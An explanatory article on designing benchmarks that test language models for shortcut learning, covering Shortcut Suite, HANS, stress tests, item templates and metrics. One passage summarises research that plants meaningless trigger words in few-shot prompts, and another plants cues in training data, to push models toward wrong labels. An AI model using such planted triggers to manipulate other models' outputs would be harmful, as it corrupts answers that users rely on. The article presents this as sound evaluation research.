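# Building and using benchmarks that test language models for several kinds of shortcut

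## What a shortcut is and what a suite of shortcut tests contains

In research on language models, a shortcut is a surface cue that often gives a model the right answer without the reasoning the task calls for. For example, the sentence "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" does not imply "The professor recommended the bankers", since it was the manager who recommended them. But the first sentence contains every word of the second, consecutively and in the same order, so anyone who only matched words would think the second followed. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemini-Pro, a Google model of the period, made this mistake. Its written analysis restated the first sentence correctly and then called the two "syntactically identical".

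The pair belongs to Shortcut Suite, a benchmark that covers six types of shortcut. Such a suite combines several test sets and breaks down the results so that readers can see which cues mislead which models, and with which prompting methods.

The task in the example is natural language inference (NLI). A model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). Yuan and colleagues built mainly on NLI because all six of their cues can occur in it.

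The usual definition, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), is that shortcuts are decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier recognises cows on grassland but fails when they are elsewhere, because it had learned the grass. In another, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. Work on language models mostly uses "shortcut" for the cue itself, such as the grass or the token. One wrong answer is little evidence of a shortcut, since a model can slip on any sentence. The cue must predict the answer in familiar data, and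 the model's wrong answers must be the ones the cue predicts. The phenomenon is also called spurious correlation or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to solve simple intellectual tasks but was picking up involuntary cues from its handler.

In both examples, ordinary testing misses the shortcut because the test set comes from the same source as the training data, so the cue still works. For example, the cows in the test set also stand on grass.

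NLI data contain cues that work just as well. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched the training set of MultiNLI, a standard collection of almost 400,000 pairs, for hypotheses made up of consecutive words from the premise. The correct label was entailment in 1,274 cases and something else in 72, so a model that always answered "entailment" for such pairs would be right about 95% of the time. The pattern probably arises from how paid crowd workers write the hypotheses. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) suggests that deleting words from the premise is an easy way to produce something it entails.

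*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports a starker figure. A small model that saw only the hypotheses of SNLI, another large NLI dataset, labelled 61.6% of them correctly, where always giving the same answer would score 33.3%. The hypotheses therefore contain cues to the label. The same architecture scored 89.4% when it saw both sentences. Finding out whether a model that sees both relies on the cues requires items where the cue suggests the wrong label.

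### Aligned items, conflicting items and the gap between them

The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", although both premises contain all of its words. The first pair is an *aligned* item, because word overlap suggests entailment and entailment is correct. The second is a *conflicting* item, which a model that relies on overlap will get wrong. A model's *shortcut gap* is the difference between its scores on aligned and conflicting items. In the Shortcut Suite test where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, Gemini-Pro, prompted without examples, got 88.6% of aligned items and 48.6% of conflicting items right, a gap of 40 points.

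Some cues don't come in such pairs. To test negation words, Yuan and colleagues added a trivially true clause such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses of ordinary MultiNLI items, which leaves the correct labels unchanged. The unaltered items are the *base set*, which Shortcut Suite calls "Standard", and the shortcut gap is the score on the base set minus the score on the altered items. For Gemini-Pro the gap was 23.1 points (76.2% against 53.1%). This measure is less precise because the altered set mixes aligned and conflicting items. A negation word suggests contradiction, which is the correct label for about a third of the items.

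The two kinds of gap are not interchangeable, so anyone who reports one should say which two scores it compares. Gemini-Pro's 40-point gap on word runs shrinks to 27.6 points when measured against Standard. Scores on Standard and the word-run items are hard to compare partly because Standard has three possible answers and the word-run items have only two, so blind guessing scores 33% on Standard and 50% on the word-run items.

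A gap can also be negative. Gemini-Pro scored 81.3% on aligned items and 97.7% on conflicting ones when the hypothesis reused the premise's words in a different order. Reliance on word overlap can't explain the lower score on aligned items.

### Other reasons for a drop in score

A model may do worse on a test set because the items are hard. McCoy and colleagues checked this for their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Crowd workers averaged 76% on it, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, so the items are harder for people too. But the workers did about equally well on both kinds of item, with 75% correct where the answer was entailment and 77% where it was not. The models were close to perfect on the first kind and mostly below 10% on the second, a gap that difficulty alone would not produce.

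Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) tried to build the distinction into the design of *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, which has competence tests (antonyms, simple arithmetic), distraction tests (overlap, negation words, a very long premise) and noise tests (spelling mistakes). Only the distraction tests are aimed at shortcuts, but the antonym test may well have measured one too. Five of the six systems scored below 20% on the antonym pairs, whereas a model that merely lacked the knowledge should score close to the 33% expected from random guessing. "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story" share every word except one, so a model that relies on overlap will call this entailment.

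Sensitivity to harmless changes of wording seems better treated separately from shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), counts it as a shortcut and reports that changing "Passage: text" to "Passage text" in a prompt can make performance highly unstable. But a missing colon does not predict any particular answer in familiar data. Averaging over several wordings also removes much of the instability, whereas a model that relies on word overlap will tend to make the same mistake however the prompt is worded.

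Adversarial attacks make small changes to an input, often ones a person would hardly notice, to fool a model. They are related to shortcuts because a model that relies on superficial patterns is easy to fool, as Du and colleagues point out. But a successful attack does not necessarily show what the model was relying on, since the change may have been chosen only because it broke the model. Naik and colleagues gave this as one reason for not borrowing an existing attack from reading comprehension. In a shortcut test, the designers specify the cue beforehand and give every model the same items.

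### From single cues to a suite

To build their stress tests, Naik and colleagues read samples of the errors that the best sentence-encoding model of the day made on MultiNLI and sorted them by apparent cause. In the main sample, misleading word overlap accounted for 29% and negation words for 13%. They then automatically generated large test sets for six of the causes. A year later, HANS covered word overlap in more depth, with 10,000 items for each of three kinds: overlap in any order, unbroken runs of words, and complete grammatical units such as a clause. HANS is still in use. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that an ordinarily trained BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% (plus or minus 9.8) on the conflicting overlap items of HANS.

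The models in these early tests had learned the task from labelled NLI pairs, so the pairs could explain much of the problem. (For BERT, this training was *fine-tuning*, which follows earlier training on general text.) McCoy and colleagues found good evidence for this explanation when they added 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data and their models generally did very well on HANS. The result is encouraging, but a model can learn the patterns of a published test and still use the shortcut elsewhere. When the researchers left some patterns out of the added items, BERT handled a few of the missing ones but scored 0% on another.

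Newer models can do a task from a prompt alone, with no further training, so they might also pick up shortcuts from the prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* by planting shortcuts in prompts. For example, in a prompt with a handful of labelled film reviews, they attached a meaningless trigger (a word, a sign or a neutral sentence) to examples with one label, then attached the same trigger to test reviews with the opposite label. GPT2-large's accuracy fell from 63% to 22% on one set of reviews, far below chance. When they used the altered prompts on clean reviews as a control, scores moved by less than five points in all but one case, so the triggers had not simply made the prompts worse. The experiments covered only GPT-2 and OPT models, and most of the triggers were artificial.

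Song and colleagues call shortcuts of this sort *acquired*, and call those a model already has from training *instinctive*. Shortcut Suite puts its cues in the text to be judged rather than in the prompt, so it mainly detects associations a model already has. Its contribution was to combine previously separate tests of the three HANS cues, negation words (as in the stress tests), position and writing style, and to run them all on the same eight models under the same four prompt settings.

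### The grid

Running a suite of shortcut tests gives a result for each combination of model, shortcut type, prompt setting and metric. The shortcut types in Shortcut Suite, along with its base set, are listed below.

| Test set | Cue | Answer the cue suggests | Columns in the main table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none added | – | 1 |
| Lexical overlap | all words of the hypothesis occur in the premise | entailment | 2 (aligned, conflicting) |
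| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | entailment | 2 |
| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | entailment | 2 |
| Negation | a word such as "not" or "never" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 1 |
| Position | irrelevant phrases before or after the real content | none named | 1 |
| Style | the premise in the English of the Bible | none named | 1 |

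The last two rows fit the definition of a shortcut less well than the others. If nobody can say which answer a Biblical premise is supposed to suggest, a lower score on Biblical premises could mean that the model relies on style, or just that archaic English is harder to read.

The four prompt settings depend on whether the prompt includes solved examples and whether it asks for reasoning. A *zero-shot* prompt contains only the instruction and the item to be judged. A *few-shot* prompt adds some solved examples, three in Shortcut Suite. *Chain-of-thought* prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It can be used with or without examples, and any examples then include worked reasoning. The opening item came with a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, so Gemini-Pro could work through who recommended whom before answering.

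As for metrics, Yuan and colleagues used accuracy, three scores for the written explanation and the model's own stated confidence.

The main table alone contains 320 accuracies, covering eight models, four settings and ten columns. Reporting five metrics throughout would produce 1,600 numbers, some of them meaningless because there is no explanation to score unless the prompt asks for one. The suite scores explanations in only one setting, zero-shot chain-of-thought.

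It is easy to find a few numbers among the 320 that support almost any conclusion. With examples in the prompt, Gemini-Pro beat Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model, by 77.9% to 63.9% on Standard, but lost by 37.0% to 57.7% on the conflicting subsequence items. When the prompt also asked for reasoning, Gemini-Pro led on those same items by 40.5% to 38.2%. Which model seems more robust therefore depends on which cells one looks at and how one combines them. Some differences will also be due to chance. Eight models form 28 pairs, and comparing each pair in all 40 combinations of setting and column takes 1,120 comparisons. Even if the models were equally good, about 56 of the differences would be significant at the usual 5% level.

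The models in that table are GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro, three sizes of Llama 2, ChatGLM3-6B and Mistral-7B. They date from 2023, so their scores are useful for checking how a suite behaves but don't show how current systems perform. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4o eight examples and measured 88% on HANS and 91% on ordinary SNLI items. Half of the HANS items are conflicting, so 88% overall implies at least about 76% on that half, where the models that McCoy and colleagues tested mostly scored under 10%. GPT-4o scored 78% on the stress tests.

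In February 2026 a question spread on social media: "The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" The short distance is a cue that suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. In a follow-up test of 53 models, five answered correctly across repeated trials. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 scenarios of this kind, each in two versions. In one version, called a conflicting item, an unstated constraint overrules the cue. In the other, a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes the constraint, so the cue points to the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was correct in practically every trial with the constraint. Without the constraint, it still chose the cautious option 18% of the time, compared with 10% for human raters. It ranked first of ten models on the conflicting items alone, but fourth on the pairs.

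## Choosing which kinds of shortcut to cover

Three of the six shortcut types in Shortcut Suite concern word overlap, so an average over the six gives overlap half the weight. A model that doesn't rely on overlap but is misled by negation words will do fairly well on that average, and might do badly on a suite that covers different shortcuts.

### A selection procedure

A workable way to draw up the list has five steps:

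1. Collect candidate cues.
2. For each cue, write down which wrong answer it predicts.
3. Show that cue and answer go together in real data, or that models behave as if they did.
4. Merge cues that make the same models fail on the same items.
5. State which candidates the suite omits, and why.

Reading a model's mistakes can suggest candidates, but only cues that a human reader notices. Naik and colleagues saw no obvious source for 26% of the errors in their main sample. Checklists help when test writers know the format well. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of medical questions with images, lists giveaways in multiple-choice options, such as a correct option that is much longer than the others or is the only one that fits the grammar of the question.

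Step 2 matters because without a predicted answer, any drop in accuracy could be mistaken for evidence of a shortcut. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) follows this step strictly. It adds hints attributed to various sources to 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of five language groups. Every misleading hint for a given question points to the same wrong option, which the designers picked at random beforehand. Replacing the hint with neutral filler can show how often a model would have chosen that option anyway.

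For step 3, McCoy and colleagues' counts of MultiNLI pairs are an example of evidence from data. Evidence from behaviour can come from varying the strength of a cue. Li and colleagues, who wrote the car-wash pairs, also tested 14 models on 19 scenarios, each with a strong, a medium and a weak version of the same cue. Accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one, which is hard to explain unless the cue itself affects the answers.

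The two kinds of evidence can conflict. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, examined a Ukrainian bank of exam questions for judges. Always choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Yet *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that when options differ only subtly, models answering questions about pictures often give more weight to an option's length than to the picture. Length therefore belongs in a suite for studying models' habits, even though it explains little about scores on the Ukrainian exam.

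### The three overlap types

Lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent are nested. Every complete grammatical unit of a premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and every unbroken run consists of words from the premise. The counts that McCoy and colleagues give for MultiNLI are nested too, so subtraction shows what each narrower cue adds:

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Other label | Cue is right |
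|---|---|---|---|
| words from the premise, but not an unbroken run | 884 | 189 | 82% |
| an unbroken run, but not a complete unit | 270 | 14 | 95% |
| a complete unit | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Training on these pairs gives a model some reason to rely on unbroken runs of words more than on scattered words, but no reason to treat complete units differently from other runs. The 261 pairs that contradict the overlap cue do little to reduce a model's reliance on it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model can learn to treat negation as an exception and still rely on overlap elsewhere.

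Comparing scores across models can help show whether they treat the three cues alike. Checking whether a model fails on the same items is impossible, because McCoy and colleagues made sure that no item in one set also qualified for a narrower one. Across the eight models in Shortcut Suite, zero-shot accuracy on the conflicting subsequence items correlates at 0.93 with accuracy on the conflicting constituent items. The two sets therefore seem to duplicate each other, though eight models are few and general ability explains part of any such correlation. With zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts, the correlation falls to 0.63. Under these prompts, GPT-4 scored 61.3% on subsequence items and 94.0% on constituent items, while GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 59.3% and 35.3%.

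Accuracy also varies widely within each type. Among the lexical overlap items, BERT got 39% right when the premise joined two people with "and" ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not imply "The actor saw the doctor"). It got none right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. A sensible compromise is to keep all three sets but treat them as one type, overlap, so that they don't count three times in an average.

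### Shortcut or distraction

When adding text to an item lowers accuracy, the reason may be a misleading cue in the text or just the presence of extra text. Negation words are a good example because the obvious control is a similar clause without one.

Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to the hypotheses in one test and "and true is true" in another. Averaged over their six systems, accuracy fell from 70.5% on the unaltered items to 53.3% with "and true is true" and 47.2% with "and false is not true". The phrase without a negation word therefore produced about three quarters of the drop seen with the negated phrase.

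Shortcut Suite allows a rougher version of this comparison because its position set adds five clauses such as "and red is red" to the end of some hypotheses. GPT-4 scored 71.2% on those items, apparently with the zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, and 58.3% on the negation set with that prompt, so negation words seem to have lowered its score further. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 50.7% and 51.5% respectively, which gives no sign that negation had an extra effect.

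The labels that models choose are even better evidence. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B answered "contradiction" more often when the negation clauses were added, as they would if they relied on the shortcut. Llama 2 13B's zero-shot accuracy barely changed (54.3% on Standard, 54.6% with negation), so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect. Negation is worth including in the suite if the builders add the control clause and count the "contradiction" answers.

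The position shortcut is less clear, because Yuan and colleagues don't say which label it should favour. They put repeated clauses at the start or end of the premise or the hypothesis, and seven of the eight models did worst when the clauses came at the start of one of them. They take this as a sign that models rely on the beginnings of sentences, but they also classify such mistakes as "distraction". In their example, the premise repeats "red is red" several times before the real sentence. The model describes the premise as a series of repetitions, overlooks the real sentence and answers "neutral".

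That example suggests a way to repair the test. A model that reads only the filler should answer "neutral" whatever the correct label is. The example Naik and colleagues give for very long premises also fits, since it is a contradiction that their model labelled neutral. If the designers predict "neutral" in advance and the wrong answers are mostly neutral, they have a reasonable case for calling position a shortcut, because the rule that the important content comes first often works on ordinary text.

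No such prediction is available for the premises in Biblical English. In an open peer review, *Review of: "Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?"*, Lituiev (2025) objects that the paper does not explain why Biblical English is a shortcut "rather than a mere perturbation". To count as a shortcut, the style would have to lead a model to skip the normal reasoning and assume a certain label. Lituiev also asks why the paper uses Biblical English rather than, say, Shakespearean, and points out that it does not separate the negation, position and style results by correct label.

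Yuan and colleagues could best reply by starting from the broad definition by Geirhos and colleagues, which covers any rule that works on standard benchmarks but not beyond them. Rewriting a premise in Biblical English is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, yet it lowered GPT-4's score by up to 15.6 points. Under that definition, whatever rule GPT-4 was using is a shortcut, even if no one can name the label it favours. Yuan and colleagues could add that models do learn links between style and label, since Song and colleagues cite evidence of this for examples in a prompt.

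The reply doesn't quite work. Nothing in Shortcut Suite links Biblical English to a label, so evidence about prompts that do make such a link supports a different test. And if every failure on unfamiliar text shows a shortcut, then spelling mistakes and rare dialects count as shortcuts too, and the term no longer helps explain why a model failed. The scores also support the reviewer's view. Across the eight models, zero-shot accuracy on Biblical premises correlates at 0.97 with accuracy on Standard, compared with 0.76 for the negation set, so the style set mostly ranks models by general NLI ability.

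Builders who want to keep the set could report it separately, as a test of robustness to unfamiliar English. To turn it into a shortcut test, they would need to find a label that models favour when the premise is Biblical, and check that other archaic styles don't have the same effect.

### Other ways to divide the field

Shortcut Suite covers four of the ten types of shortcut in the survey by Song and colleagues: overlap, position, style and "lexicon", which includes negation words. It omits the other six, including a preference for certain label names and associations between a concept, such as cities, and a label. It also leaves out whole tasks, such as question answering, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Several other benchmarks start from different material.

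**Cues in multiple-choice options.** Designers can test for a cue they have identified by altering a single property of the options. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) lengthens either the correct option or a wrong one, which produces both aligned and conflicting items. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris" becomes "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine".

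Another test is to hide the question and see whether a model can still find the answer. Ovcharov did this with 11,990 exam questions, each with four options, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly 38.3% of the time. Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku tended to get right, which left 8,128, but GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of these correctly without seeing the question. Haiku's score could not be explained by the length or position of the options, or by a search for them in the text of Ukrainian laws. Ovcharov concludes that the correct options are more plausible as statements of law.

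Hiding the question can reveal cues that nobody has thought to list, but it doesn't identify them, and some of what it detects may be harmless. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe a question with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer it properly. To tell these apart, the researchers ask models to guess the missing question, and count a shortcut only if the models choose the right option but guess the wrong question. The distinction matters because *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models relied on shallow cues only some of the time, and more often used strategies such as inferring the question.

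**Stopping at one correct option.** Most multiple-choice tests have exactly one right answer per question, so a model can stop as soon as it finds it. *MMLU-Pro+* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi, 2024) tests for this shortcut by adding an option of the form "Both X and Y are correct" to 7,871 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. Both statements are correct in 3,718 of the changed questions, only one is correct in 2,124, and neither is correct in 2,029. Average accuracy fell by 14.3 points to 60.6% for GPT-4o and by 8.5 points to 67.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

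A model with this habit should choose the option that used to be correct, so the wrong answer to look for is known in advance. Whether choosing it shows poor reasoning is debatable. One question asks what number multiplied by 4 equals 36, and the options include 9, 36/4 and "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct". Four of the six models chose 9, which is true, and they may only have missed the convention that the most complete answer is the correct one. The false pairs are meant to catch a model that picks "both" whenever it can, but this strategy would still be right on 47% of the altered questions.

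**Arithmetic shortcuts that are sometimes right.** A quick way to work out 98 × 14 is to subtract 2 × 14 from 100 × 14. This method is valid, so it isn't a shortcut in the sense used for the other tests, but a model can go wrong by assuming that such a method is available when it isn't. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 4,800 items for studying this, made from 50 templates in each of eight categories, filled with numbers of four different lengths. Each problem comes in three versions, in which a quick method works well, helps a little or doesn't work.

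When asked whether a problem had a quick solution, GPT-4o-mini always answered yes, even for problems that had none. Llama-3.1-8B did best of the five models on those problems, but it correctly answered no for only 21% of them. The models did not overuse quick methods when simply asked to reason step by step. For problems with numbers of one of the middle lengths, they used a quick method in only 20–39% of the answers where it would have worked well.

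*Break the Chain* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier dataset, ShortcutQA, with 449 problems chosen because a quick method suits them. It can show whether models use quick methods, but testing whether models misuse them requires a set like SenseMath, which includes versions of problems where those methods don't work.

**Words against tone or face.** *Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents MR-Bench, in which models judge whether a speaker in a video clip is expressing a positive or negative sentiment. Human annotators checked 900 of the clips. In 620 of these the words are misleading, often because the speaker is being sarcastic, and in the other 280 the words are right but a facial expression or gesture is misleading. The best model without special training got 32.7% of the 620 right, where guessing would score 50%. The models were fairly small open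 ones, such as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, so these scores don't show what the strongest current systems can do. Three models that could watch the clips without sound scored 46 to 53 points lower when they also received a transcript, which is good evidence that the words misled them.

The benchmark also shows the danger of testing a cue in one direction only. Wang and colleagues reversed every answer from a model that saw only the transcripts. The reversed answers scored 94.4% on the 620 clips with misleading words and 0.7% on the other 280. This is partly because the researchers had kept a clip for the larger group only if most of a panel of text-only models misread its transcript. But any set made up entirely of items with a misleading cue has this weakness, because a model can score well by answering the opposite of what the cue suggests. Anyone who adds a cue to the list should therefore also plan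 items on which following it is correct.

All of these schemes sort items by the misleading cue. Li and colleagues also sorted theirs by the constraint that should have overruled the cue. Their 500-prompt test combines four kinds of cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with five kinds of constraint. On the prompts with a constraint, average accuracy ranged from 74.0% (short distances) to 91.2% across cues, and from 61.5% to 93.3% across constraints. The constraint with the lowest accuracy was that an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. Sorting these prompts by cue alone would have hidden the larger differences between constraints.

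### One shared task or several natural ones

Testing every cue on the same task makes the results easier to compare. The negation, position and style sets in Shortcut Suite all alter the same 3,000 MultiNLI items, so they share the same subject matter, labels and chance level. A builder can also check whether a model gets the same items wrong in all three sets, which is the most direct test of whether the sets duplicate each other.

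A shared task may not suit every cue. Song and colleagues note that overlap requires two texts, so it can't occur in ordinary text classification. Position is awkward to test in NLI but easier in question answering where a model copies the answer from a passage. There, a model that favours the opening will give a specific wrong answer. Results from a shared task also may not hold for other tasks.

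Yuan and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They added their negation clauses to sentences from SST-2, a standard dataset of sentences labelled positive or negative. For overlap, they used paraphrase identification, where a model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. They compared scores on Quora Question Pairs, a set of ordinary questions, with scores on PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The table shows the drop in zero-shot accuracy, in percentage points, next to the main NLI result for negation.

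| Model | Negation, NLI | Negation, sentiment | Overlap, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.9 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini-Pro | 23.1 | 4.9 | 28.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.4 | 8.0 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.3 | 4.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.3 | 0.7 | 19.7 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 7.2 | 5.0 | 15.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning is common across tasks, and the direction of the errors supports this. Models answered "negative" more often after the negation clauses, and "duplicate" more often when the texts overlapped. But a model's result on one task can be a poor guide to its result on another. Negation lowered GPT-4's score more than any other model's in NLI, but less than most in sentiment analysis. Across the eight models, the two negation columns have a correlation of about −0.1. Gemini-Pro got nearly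 all the conflicting lexical overlap items right in NLI, but it had the largest drop on the paraphrase pairs, from 75.9% to 47.4%.

The sizes of the drops are harder to interpret. Negation lowered scores by an average of 12.4 points in NLI and 4.0 in sentiment analysis, but sentiment analysis has two labels instead of three, and most models already scored above 84% on it. For overlap, the altered and unaltered pairs come from different datasets, so PAWS may simply be harder. Outside NLI, Yuan and colleagues tested negation only in sentiment analysis and overlap only in paraphrase identification, so we can't tell from these figures whether overlap is the more harmful cue there or paraphrase identification is the more fragile task.

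A mixed design avoids much of this. It can use NLI, or another task that suits most of the cues, for the main comparison, and also include at least two of the same cues in a second task. Paraphrase identification would work as the second task because each example has two texts that can overlap, and a builder could add the negation clauses to the same pairs.

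## Making the test items and checking them

Each cue on the list needs items that contain it, have a known correct answer and otherwise differ as little as possible from ordinary items. Builders mainly use four methods: filling in templates, adding a statement that is always true, rewriting texts in another style, and planting the cue in the data a model learns from.

### Templates with known labels

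A template is a sentence pattern with blanks. One template in HANS, the overlap test by McCoy and colleagues, pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". It can produce the pair "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Whichever words fill the blanks, the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, so a builder who has checked the template knows the label of every item it produces. For each of the three kinds of overlap, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where overlap gives the right answer and five where it misleads, and generated 1,000 items from each template.

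The words in test items need to be chosen carefully. "The student read the book" does not imply "The book read the student", but a model could reject that hypothesis just because books can't read. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly. Similarly, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not imply "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model might miss this if it had only seen "believed" with a person as its object. For such items, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant construction in the MultiNLI training set, so that a model trained on it had a chance to learn those constructions.

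The main weakness of templates is that they produce items that are too similar. Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT correctly labelled "The doctor resigned" as not following 49% of the time, but never did so for "The lawyer danced". The two templates differ only in which clause the hypothesis repeats, so a test with just one of them would have given a very different result. A thousand items from one template therefore give much less information than a thousand independent items, and adding templates usually helps more than adding items. Shortcut Suite takes 3,000 HANS items for each kind of overlap, or 300 per template.

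Templates can also introduce their own cues. After McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on other HANS-like items, it got every item wrong in one pattern, where a passive premise entails its hypothesis. The passive premises that remained in training mostly had the opposite label, so BERT may have learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". Each template therefore needs a similar-looking counterpart with the other label.

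### Adding a statement that is always true

This method reuses ordinary items. If *q* is any sentence and *s* is a tautology (a statement that is true in every situation), then "*q* and *s*" is true in exactly the situations where *q* is true (*q* ∧ *s* ≡ *q*). So replacing one with the other in the premise or the hypothesis can't change whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open.

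Naik and colleagues built their distraction tests on this argument, and Yuan and colleagues reused it for the negation and position sets in Shortcut Suite. A builder takes a labelled pair, appends a true clause that contains the cue, and keeps the label. For example, Yuan and colleagues took the MultiNLI premise "They are all quotations from the Old Testament Book of Aunt Ruth" and added "and green is not red" to its hypothesis, "Every one of them is quotations from the Old Testament".

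The argument fails if the added statement isn't always true. Yuan and colleagues drew each negation clause at random from a list of six. One of them, "and history never change", is not a tautology, and most people would call it false. About 500 of the 3,000 items should contain it. In about a third of those, the original hypothesis followed from the premise but the extended one doesn't, so about 167 labels are wrong, or 5.6% of the set. If the clause counts as false, the neutral items also become contradictions, doubling the wrong labels to about 333.

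These errors are especially harmful because their effects look like those of the shortcut. A model that answers "contradiction" because history does change would seem to have been misled by the word "never". Reporting accuracy separately for each added clause would help expose such mistakes.

### Rewriting texts in another style

To test for shortcuts based on style, a builder has a model rewrite each text in a different style and assumes that the label still holds. Yuan and colleagues used STRAP, a model built to change a text's style, to rewrite premises in Biblical English. One result begins "And Severn said unto him, Thou and thy friends are not welcome here".

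When a model rewrites a review in a different style, no logical argument guarantees that the label stays correct. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 2 70B to rewrite restaurant and business reviews from Yelp in several styles. The prompts for formal and casual English asked the model to keep the meaning, but those for the styles of Shakespeare and Hemingway did not. GPT-4 then rated how similar the attitude of each rewritten review was to that of the original, on a scale where 4 means 75% similar and 5 means 100%. The formal reviews averaged 4.10 and the Shakespearean ones 4.12.

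Zhou and colleagues take these ratings as a sign of high quality. But the label is the review's star rating, so a small change in attitude could turn a four-star review into a three-star one. They acknowledge that the labels of middling reviews may have shifted. They also note that a low limit on output length can cut off long reviews, while a high limit can lead the model to pad short ones with irrelevant text.

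A useful control is to have the same model paraphrase each text in plain modern English. If scores fall on the paraphrases, rewriting itself causes some of the drop. Any further drop on the Biblical or Shakespearean versions is better evidence that style affects scores, provided that reviewers find the labels still correct equally often in the paraphrases and the styled versions.

### Planting a cue at a set strength

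Builders can also create a link between a cue and a label in the training data, which lets them choose its strength. Zhou and colleagues did this for seven types of cue, grouped into three classes.

| Class | Type | Goes with high ratings | Goes with low ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Single term | the word "honestly" | no such word |
| Occurrence | Synonym | one of 15 phrases, such as "frankly speaking" | no such phrase |
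| Occurrence | Category | "I wrote this review in [country]" | "I wrote this review in [city]" |
| Style | Register | formal English | casual English |
| Style | Author | Shakespeare | Hemingway |
| Concept | Occurrence | a remark about a beer's aroma | a remark about its appearance |
| Concept | Correlation | praise for the aroma | complaints about the aroma |

The two concept types use beer reviews, where the task is to predict the rating of how the beer feels in the mouth. The other five use both Yelp reviews and Go Emotions, a set of short texts for which the model predicts one of four emotions, from neutral to excitement, instead of a rating. The countries and cities in the test sets never appear in training, so a model can exploit that cue only if it has learned the categories "country" and "city" rather than particular names.

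On Yelp, the chance of adding "honestly" to a training review depends on its star rating. It is 0% for one star, 25% for two, 50% for three, 75% for four and 100% for five, multiplied by a strength parameter λ between 0 and 1:

P(add "honestly" | *r* stars) = λ × (*r* − 1) / 4

Zhou and colleagues trained models at λ = 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Their normal test set always uses λ = 1. A second version, the *anti-test* set, reverses the probabilities, so every one-star review contains "honestly" and no five-star review does. The shortcut gap is the score on the normal test set minus the score on the anti-test set.

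The formula shows how well the cue predicts the rating. Each rating is equally common, so the best rule based on "honestly" alone is to answer five stars when the word is present and one star when it is absent. This rule is right for (1 + λ)/5 of the reviews in the training data and none in the anti-test set. Its training accuracy is therefore 40% at full strength (λ = 1) and 32% at λ = 0.6, compared with 20% for guessing.

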